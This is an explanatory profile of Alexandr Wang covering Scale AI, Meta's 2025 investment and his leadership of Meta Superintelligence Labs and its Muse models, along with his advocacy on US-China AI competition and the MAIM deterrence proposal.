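# Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer

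## From Scale AI to Meta: the 2025 deal

Alexandr Wang, 29, is an American entrepreneur who has been chief AI officer of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, since June 2025. He leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division responsible for Meta's AI research, models and products. The division is named after its aim, superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. Wang came to Meta from Scale AI, which he co-founded at 19 and ran for nine years. Scale supplied human-made data used to train other companies' AI models. Wang has also campaigned for the United States to beat China in AI, and in November 2026 he published an essay warning that humanity may lose control of superintelligence.

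### What Scale AI sold

Data labelling means paying people to annotate, write or rate examples from which AI models learn. Scale's early customers were building self-driving cars. A car's cameras take huge numbers of street photos, but a model cannot learn from them what a pedestrian looks like until someone marks the pedestrians. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how people drew boxes around a pedestrian or a dog in a photo. The carmaker's engineers then train a model to draw such boxes itself, correcting its parameters wherever its boxes differ from the human ones. After training on enough photos, the model can find pedestrians in streets that no worker has marked. General Motors and Toyota both bought labelling from Scale.

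Language models need another kind of label, because a chatbot question rarely has one right answer. Workers write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Workers also compare two of the model's answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Training on these preferences, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. In August 2023 OpenAI named Scale its "preferred partner" for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

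As AI models improved, Scale needed people who could judge a diagnosis or a proof as well as people who could label photos. It therefore recruited better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Metz (2025) in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Scale ran its image work through a subsidiary called Remotasks and its language-model work through another called Outlier.

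Wang started Scale AI in 2016 with Lucy Guo, whom he knew from the question-and-answer site Quora. Guo left in 2018 over what she called a "division in culture and ambition alignment", as quoted by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Investors valued Scale at more than $1 billion in 2019, $7.3 billion in 2021 and $13.8 billion in May 2024, when Amazon and Meta invested. Revenue reached $870 million in 2024. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts the company's total revenue since its founding at $2.5 billion, and 2024 and 2025 account for about three-quarters of that.

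Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta were all Scale customers at some point. They were also rivals, and a lab's orders for training data reveal some of its models' weaknesses and what it plans to teach them next. Scale could serve all of them only as long as each trusted it to keep those orders confidential.

The US government was the other large customer. Scale first contracted with the Department of Defense in 2020, and in January 2022 it won a $250 million contract to give federal agencies access to its tools. In 2023 it put a language-model system called Donovan on a classified Army network. In March 2025 Scale and other companies won Thunderforge, a project that uses AI to help commanders plan the movement of ships and planes.

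Scale tested models as well as supplying training data for them. In 2023 it set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab, and in February 2025 it became an outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then responsible for testing advanced models. Its best-known test is Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The exam consists of very hard questions from experts in many academic fields and was meant to leave room for improvement after models had mastered older tests. Testing could also help Scale sell training data, because Scale Evaluation, a product introduced in April 2025, finds a model's weak points and flags where more data would help.

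Scale's low-paid labelling work drew serious criticism. Many Remotasks workers in the Philippines were freelance contractors whom labour law does not protect. The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that late payment was common, that some workers received only a few per cent of what the platform had promised them, and that pay for some tasks fell below one cent after Remotasks opened to workers in India and Venezuela. Scale replied that late or interrupted payments were exceedingly rare and that it was continually improving the pay system. In 2022, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had found that the platform met the minimum standard on one of ten criteria for fair work. That score supports the critics on general working conditions, though it does not show how often pay was late. In early 2024 Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and several other countries, citing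 administrative and operational reasons. Workers then sued Scale in the United States. Two suits, in December 2024 and January 2025, alleged wage theft and the misclassification of employees as contractors. In a third, several contractors alleged psychological harm from the disturbing material they had to review.

### Why Zuckerberg called

Meta's language models, called Llama, were open-weight, meaning that Meta published the trained parameters so that anyone could run or modify them. The 2023 and 2024 versions had done well, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not. Goldman (2025) recounts in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that critics complained of a rushed release and too little disclosure, and suspected Meta of inflating the performance figures. Meta also seemed to be falling behind China's DeepSeek, which gave its models away too.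 In June, Meta had still not released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which it had previewed in April as its most powerful yet.

Meta was also losing people. Three of its leading researchers had left a year earlier to found a startup, and the engineer Boris Cherny went to Anthropic, where he created the coding agent Claude Code.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began asking outsiders for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes what followed. Zuckerberg recalled that they spoke for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", meaning that a lab does not need many people, but the ones it has must be exceptionally good. The second was a willingness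 to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with where Llama 4 was heading and was prepared to rebuild the team.

The two men gave this account themselves on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* eighteen months later, and it is somewhat neat, like a founding story. But it fits what Meta did next. To follow these two principles, Meta needed somebody who could persuade the best researchers at other labs to leave, rather than an expert in data labelling, and Wang had spent years selling to those labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's `AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) describes him as such a keen networker that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once jokingly told him to tone it down.

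### The terms, and why Meta bought only a stake

Meta and Scale announced the deal on 12 June 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), gives the investment as $14.35 billion. Meta paid in cash and its shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang moved to Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board. The companies also agreed that Scale would produce more data for Meta's models.

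At least part of the money went to Scale's employees and investors rather than into the company's operations. Bloomberg put Wang's own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion.

At the May 2024 valuation, a 49% stake in Scale would have cost about $6.8 billion. Meta paid more than twice that a year later, for a company whose revenue grew by roughly 15% in 2025. Expected growth and the value of a secure supply of data can explain part of the difference, but it is hard to explain all of it without assuming that Meta paid several billion dollars for Wang and the handful of colleagues who came with him.

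Buying all of Scale would have meant a review by US antitrust regulators. A non-voting minority stake does not require one, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Daily Sabah (2025), although regulators may still investigate if they suspect a deal was designed to escape review. Meta had particular reason to care about this. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already pursuing the company over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Other large technology companies had made similar arrangements. Microsoft hired the chief executive and key staff of Inflection AI without buying the company, and Google did much the same with Character.AI, as did Amazon with Adept.

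Meta's non-voting stake gave it real but partial protection from antitrust scrutiny. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, called the non-voting stake a smart choice in Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*, but said the FTC might still want to look at the deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted enforcers to investigate it and block it if it unlawfully squashed competition. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) identifies two parts of the Clayton Act they could use: Section 7, which covers mergers and acquisitions, and Section 8, which covers people who sit on the boards of competing companies. Section 8 could be relevant to Wang's double role, but it would have been awkward to argue that the two companies competed in June 2025, when Scale was mainly Meta's supplier.

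A partial purchase was also attractive, at least in theory, because it let Scale tell OpenAI, Google and others that it was still an independent company.

### What happened to Scale

Within a week of the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties. OpenAI's spokesperson said the decision predated the deal, because OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months, which supports this account. But the week before OpenAI confirmed the phase-out, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had signalled that the company intended to keep working with Scale. Most likely, OpenAI was already relying less on Scale, and the Meta deal made it easier to leave.

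In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Meta's hiring can explain very little of this reduction, since only about ten people went there with Wang.

Jason Droege, previously Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive and shifted the company's investment from labelling towards building AI applications for businesses and governments. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported that by September he was publicly arguing that Scale was still growing. Scale reported revenue of just under $1 billion for 2025, which supported his claim.

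In July 2026 Scale AI's board appointed Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as permanent chief executive. Scale AI (2026) announced the appointment with a tribute from Wang and identified him as chairman of the board. A senior Meta executive therefore now chairs a company in which Meta's shares have no vote. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months.

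Scale's old business kept shrinking. In December 2026 the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that supplies data to the leading AI labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider report. A Scale spokesperson said the company was still investing in that work. Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves. If that is correct, their 2025 break with Scale was less complete than it first looked.

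### The memo of 30 June 2025

Eighteen days after the deal, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in an internal memo that Wang would be the company's first chief AI officer. In the memo, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation". He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and set the company the goal of "personal superintelligence for everyone", Meta's term for giving every person a highly capable AI of their own. Goldman warned that Meta's scientists might not welcome a leader who was not a computer scientist.

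Zuckerberg moved nearly all of Meta's AI work into the new division, MSL, including the teams that built the company's foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind its products), the product teams, and FAIR, the long-term research lab that the computer scientist Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub and a longtime investor in Scale, would lead MSL alongside Wang and take charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers Meta had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and announced a new lab within MSL to develop the next generation of Meta's models.

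## Running TBD Lab, and the doubts about a leader who is not a researcher

The lab that Zuckerberg announced in the memo became TBD Lab, which trains Meta's large language models. Wang runs it himself and also leads all of MSL. He had spent nine years selling data to companies that train such models but had never trained one, and in January 2026 Meta's best-known scientist complained publicly about his inexperience. TBD Lab has since brought Meta close to the leading AI companies, though Wang's part in that is harder to establish.

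### How Wang organised the work

Wang had an experienced researcher working under him from the start. In July 2025 Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, as MSL's chief scientist. Zhao had co-written the original ChatGPT paper and worked on o1, OpenAI's first model to reason step by step before answering. Wagner (2025) reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that Zhao would answer to Wang, and quoted Zuckerberg's remark that Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one".

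In August Wang led a reorganisation of MSL, by then an operation of thousands of people according to Fortune (2025). It now had four groups:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, trains the language models.
- FAIR does long-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman, turns the models into apps and features.
- MSL Infra builds and maintains the computing systems that the other groups use.

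TBD Lab began small. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a visit in September 2025, when a couple of dozen researchers worked beside Zuckerberg's desk in an area that requires a special badge. By June 2026 the lab had about 100 researchers, and other Meta staff had occasionally tried to sneak in, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*. Fortune (2026) reported that Wang and Zuckerberg had offered people at rival labs packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

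Wang kept the hierarchy flat. In January 2026 an organisation chart by The Information showed nearly 30 leaders and researchers reporting directly to him. By October the number was above 200, according to the summary in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of Wang's interview with the podcaster David Senra. Meeting each of 200 people for half an hour a month would take 100 hours, so he cannot supervise them closely, and they must largely direct themselves or one another. Wang compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds are worth more than all the rest, and contrasts it with building a skyscraper, where steady work brings steady progress. If he is right, a lab gains more from letting many good people search than from planning their work in detail.

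In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs in the older parts of MSL, which had about 3,000 employees that year. According to a headline in TBPN Digest, which summarises a technology talk show, the company protected its highest-paid new hires.

Wang does not control all of Meta's AI work. In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering unit under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Fortune quoted an internal memo that called the unit's product a "data engine". Data was Wang's speciality, so the unit's position outside his division is a little surprising.

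Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, has since left TBD Lab for OpenAI after seven months. Russ Salakhutdinov, Meta's vice-president of AI research, had also left by June 2026, and Meta gave his title to the computer scientist Dawn Song that month, according to *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026). Luke Metz joined from OpenAI in August and now reports to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Wang has also set up a safety team that staff call TBA, for "To Be Aligned". The four groups from August 2025 are still in place in December 2026. Friedman runs products, and Wang reports to Zuckerberg.

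### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. The reorganisation made him Wang's subordinate. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Financial Times report that he planned to leave and start a company. He left that month.

LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang "learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", but had no experience of research, how people practise it, or what attracts researchers and puts them off. Ngo (2026) reports these remarks in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. The Decoder also quotes LeCun as saying, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." LeCun also said that Zuckerberg had sidelined the whole organisation behind Llama, that many people had left, and that others would follow.

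A serious argument lies behind these remarks. The head of a lab has to decide which unfinished ideas deserve an enormous amount of computing power before anyone knows whether they work. When two excellent researchers disagree, a leader who has never done research cannot weigh their reasons and must guess whom to trust. Mistakes are slow to appear because a frontier model takes many months to train from start to finish, as Wang himself told Senra. A lab can lose most of a year to one bad choice. The best researchers can also work anywhere they like and may not stay with a boss who cannot judge their work.

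LeCun was a biased critic. He had just left a company that had put a 28-year-old above him, and he rejected the whole project Wang was hired to run. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) attributes the outburst to his disagreement with the project. LeCun has argued since the early days of ChatGPT that scaling up language models will not produce superintelligence. But he was right about the gap in Wang's experience, as Wang's career shows.

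Salakhutdinov, the other senior scientist to speak about Wang under his own name, told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had done very impressive work in a short time, and that "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen". LeCun had also conceded that Wang knows his limits but, unlike Salakhutdinov, did not think that was enough.

The harshest comments about Wang's management come from people the newspaper did not name. Some called his leadership frenetic and thought he oversold modest progress. Others doubted that Meta could lead in AI under him. One former employee said that Wang, Zuckerberg and TBD Lab had "set a pretty low bar" for their first model. Unnamed people also described a disagreement among Meta's executives, including Zuckerberg, in which Wang wanted to prioritize better models while some of the others cared more about releasing AI products quickly. Such disagreements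 are common between research labs and the companies that fund them, and this one does not on its own show that Wang was managing badly. An associate conceded that Wang had a "rough start" but thought he had since "found his groove".

Resentment among staff is better supported, because it appears in separate profiles and has obvious causes. In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal's *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), a profile published in Hebrew by Globes, credited Wang with returning Meta to the AI race but said he had stirred up resentment among employees. The Financial Times reports that Wang suggested TBD Lab had built its first model "from scratch", which annoyed people who knew it contained code and data from Llama 4. Job cuts in the same division that was paying newcomers very large sums probably added to the resentment.

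Meta told the Financial Times that Wang's record "speaks for itself" and that he had built one of the strongest research teams in the industry in less than a year. Wang has avoided a fight. In May 2026 he gave his first interview since joining Meta, to the Core Memory podcast (*Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*). According to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026), he said he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the criticism, and that LeCun had congratulated the lab on its first model. LeCun did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

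### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

By the end of 2025 Meta had spent heavily on Wang's lab and had no new model to show for it. Zuckerberg recalls discussing a bill of $100 billion or $200 billion around that time and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took Wang aside at an executive gathering in Hawaii. According to Witman's account of the *Cheeky Pint* podcast, Wang said she told him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

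Her concern was reasonable. Meta's capital spending, most of it for AI data centres and chips, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In mid-October 2026 Witman put its expected spending for the year at $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly twice as much. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that this was squeezing profit and free cash flow, the money left over after such investments. Meta can afford it as long as its advertising business keeps growing, as it did by a quarter in the year to September.

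Muse Spark, TBD Lab's first model, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg founded MSL. It ranked in the top five on tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, which was a clear recovery after Llama 4. Reviewers praised its ability to interpret images, but Wang admitted that it trailed rivals in coding, and Meta employees who tried it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders had trouble evaluating it because Meta used it mainly in its own products and gave few other companies access.

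How much of Muse Spark was new is also open to dispute. Several people told the Financial Times that TBD Lab had tried to write an entirely new codebase for training models and had run into difficulties. The finished model used some of Meta's older infrastructure, and its training drew on other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. "From scratch" is therefore an exaggeration, though reusing existing work is a sensible way for a new team to get a first model out.

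Meta was still some way behind its rivals in July, when it released Muse Spark 1.1, an update it described as competitive with them at a lower price. On the same day, Kantrowitz published an interview in which Bosworth said that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which it marketed as able to run on a personal computer. Muse Glimmer continued Meta's practice of giving models away, but it was too small to show whether TBD Lab could match the best models.

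The **Muse agent** followed on 8 September. An agent is an AI that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Muse does this around the clock on its own computer. The idea came from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became a craze early in 2026. Friedman was the first at MSL to become absorbed in it, then Wang. In February both wrote memos to Meta's board, and the team had a prototype within two weeks.

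Making the prototype reliable took seven months. Wang told Senra that OpenClaw occasionally delighted people but failed so often that most lost interest. His team therefore listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should do, wrote a test for each, and set a minimum score for release. The researchers trained successive versions of the model and ran all the tests on each. Many versions passed about 80 tests and failed 20, which Wang judged not good enough. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass them all. Fewer than 200 people worked on the model and the app together.

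Muse became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store and had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* praised it, after several days of use, as "OpenClaw for normies". Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That is very fast growth for a new app, but Meta has an unusual advantage because it can promote Muse to the 3.64 billion people who use its other apps every day. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people keep using Muse after the novelty fades, which is where OpenClaw failed.

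**Muse Wonder** arrived on 12 October, in two versions. Developers can build on the standard version for $4 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the stronger one, Muse Wonder Full, is open only to subscribers to Meta's coding product. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which amounts to an admission that Muse Spark was not one. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gives the scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number:

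| Model | Developer | Score, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |

These scores are the best evidence for Muse Wonder, because an outside firm produced them. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) similarly rated the models level with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and below Opus 5.5, but criticized their price and the lack of support for business customers.

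Meta's own figures deserve more caution. In them, Muse Wonder scores 85.6 on memory, against 81.5 for Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra, but Meta wrote the test and uses it internally. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) notes that Meta's description of the test does not give the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the four-point lead is more than chance.

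Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also addresses a suspicion, present since Llama 4, that the company trains its models to do well on well-known tests. Meta's researchers tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of task they had trained for and on kinds they had not, varying how long each model could think. At the same score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the unfamiliar ones. Meta credits its larger underlying model, which had learned more before this training began. The result is plausible, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

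The leading labs have improved their models since October, and the strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Muse Wonder was already slightly behind Opus 5.5 when it came out, so Meta is now close behind the leaders.

### Was LeCun right?

A lab led by someone who had never done AI research can get near the frontier. Within about sixteen months of its founding, Wang's division had a model, Muse Wonder, that outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index. If his inexperience were crippling, TBD Lab should have made poor technical choices and produced weak models. Muse Spark left some room for that view, but Muse Wonder leaves very little. A seasoned researcher might have done better with the same money, but there is no way to find out.

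LeCun's prediction about people has held up better. Pang, a senior recruit the lab needed to keep, left after seven months, and others went to rivals too. But AI researchers change employers constantly, and Metz had moved from OpenAI to the startup Thinking Machines and back before he joined Meta. LeCun also forecast further departures straight after complaining that Zuckerberg had sidelined the Llama teams, whose members had reason to leave whoever ran the new lab. Accomplished researchers were still joining Wang a year later, which is more telling, although Meta's pay makes it hard to know what drew them.

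None of this addresses LeCun's deeper objection, that language models will never lead to superintelligence, since Muse Wonder's scores compare it with other language models. If LeCun is right, Anthropic and OpenAI are making the same mistake as Wang.

Wang also shares credit for the results with others at Meta. Zuckerberg approved the spending and did much of the recruiting himself. Zhao and his colleagues did the science, some of which built on the Llama teams' work. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta changed its leader, researchers and computing power at nearly the same time, so a comparison with Llama 4 cannot separate their effects. The comparison does suggest that Meta's wealth was not enough by itself, since the company was already rich when it made Llama 4.

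Wang's contribution is easiest to see in the decisions he made or pushed for. He argued for better models when other executives wanted products sooner, and he kept the lab small and flat. The clearest example is the Muse agent. In February 2026, when most of the industry was trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding, Wang made personal agents a top priority in planning Meta's models. He then held the agent back until it passed every test on his list. That took judgement about what people would use and patience under pressure from investors, both of which he could well have learned as Scale's founder. The detailed account of that decision comes from Wang himself, and even he says Friedman saw the promise of personal agents first.

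## The case for beating China

For two years before he joined Meta, Wang urged the US government to beat China in AI. He often compared AI to nuclear technology. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and he told Congress that his upbringing had taught him how much a country depends on leading in technology. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that a country trying to dominate the world through AI invites attack.

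### What Wang asked for

In July 2023 Wang testified to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee about the obstacles to government adoption of AI and how to overcome them. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, he made the case more forcefully in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang saw an opening because the new White House was asking the industry for advice.

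The advertisement directed readers to a letter, published by Scale AI, with five recommendations. Wang argued that progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the US government put roughly 90% into algorithms. He also wrote that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use, and that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He concluded that Washington should spend more and divide the money more as the companies did. The letter gives no sources for these figures.

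In April 2025 Wang (2025) told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were tied on algorithms. He added that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". His evidence included seven data-labelling centres that China was building, and subsidies for the work. The letter and the April testimony contain these main requests:

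| Area | What Wang asked for | Related Scale business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | A National AI Data Reserve for all federal agencies, and government data made ready for AI | Preparing and labelling data |
| Computing power | A much larger share of federal AI spending | None directly |
| Energy | A plan, begun within 100 days, for the cheapest electricity in the world | None directly |
| Military and civilian adoption | A major programme using AI agents at every agency within a year | Building AI agents, including for military planning |
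| Testing | More money and influence for the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Evaluating AI models |

Scale stood to gain from three of the five. Wang was open about this. He described Scale's government contracts in his testimony and ended the letter by offering the company as a partner. He also asked Congress to make sure its policies were "flexible enough" for the new work of training and evaluating AI. At the time, Scale's contractors were suing it for allegedly misclassifying employees, so looser labour rules could have helped the company.

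Wang's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and good data does matter. But his claim that data decides the race fits poorly with his own assessment that China led on data and had drawn level on algorithms. If both were right, China should have been on course to overtake the United States, yet in December 2026 the strongest public models are still American. Either China's lead in data was smaller than Wang thought, or data matters less than he told Congress.

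### DeepSeek's chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. DeepSeek had apparently built it for far less than American companies were spending. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Wang told CNBC that China had quickly caught up. He also said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that US export controls barred from sale to China. If so, R1 was possible partly because those controls had failed, and better enforcement might slow China down. If DeepSeek had instead found a much more efficient way to train models, tighter controls would help less.

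Wang offered no proof, and the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. This doesn't contradict Wang, because a company can own many more chips than it uses in one training run. A week after Davos, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used legally acquired H800s. Wang's total was therefore plausible, but most of the chips probably weren't H100s.

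Wang was right that the gap between the US and China had shrunk, but he exaggerated when he called the race "neck-and-neck" in April. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in 2025, and the best Chinese models still trail by some months. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, took R1 as a reason for the two countries to work together. A strategy of winning is hard to justify when a rival can nearly close the lead in a year or two.

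### How the threat of sabotage is meant to work

Wang's co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy* were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They divide their strategy into three parts:

- **Deterrence** should stop any state from using superintelligence to dominate the others.
- **Nonproliferation** should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' parameters against theft and build in safeguards against misuse.
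- **Competitiveness** should make a country stronger through AI, for example by manufacturing chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan.

The deterrence part introduces Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states will deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps even ones that make nuclear arsenals useless. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully, and they would also have reason to fear that it would lose control of the AI and endanger them too. So they would try to wreck the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not start.

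Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then interfere secretly, for instance by having a hacker or an insider corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then bomb the data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want ways for states to check on one another's projects.

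This is why they oppose a government race for a monopoly on superintelligence. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China would notice such an enormous project and would not wait for it to succeed. The project would provoke the sabotage, and possibly the war, that it was meant to make unnecessary. Haste would also make the winner more likely to lose control of what it had built.

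### When the threat deters and when it fails

Suppose the United States is ahead and is deciding whether to make an all-out attempt at superintelligence. Holding back is worth 0 to it. Success is worth 100, and an attempt that China stops costs 50 in ruined equipment and the risk of war. These numbers are invented, but they show what the threat depends on. If *q* is the probability that China stops the attempt, the attempt is worth

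100 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q*.

This is negative only if *q* is above two-thirds, so China's threat deters the United States only if sabotage is quite likely to work. For that, China must notice the attempt, be willing to act, and succeed. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, *q* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The attempt is then worth about −9, and the United States holds back. But if China has only a 60% chance of noticing in time, *q* falls to about 49%, the attempt is worth about 27, and the United States goes ahead.

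The loss from being stopped matters just as much. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives up its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. If they are right, the 50 in the example should be close to 0, and trying is worthwhile unless failure is almost certain.

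Hendrycks and Khoja answer this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which Wang did not co-write. They argue that a determined state would face growing pressure and would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. They add that the threat could be useful even if it only persuaded that state to choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it requires conceding that the race might continue.

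### Three objections

**A rival's progress may be hard to see.** In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States could also overestimate China's progress, and attack after seeing it stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service. American experts and officials could not agree on what hardware DeepSeek had, which supports Arnold's argument, since chips are supposed to be easier to track than algorithms.

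Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. This is true, but a threat still cannot deter a project that nobody notices. Inspections are the better answer, though they require the suspected state to cooperate.

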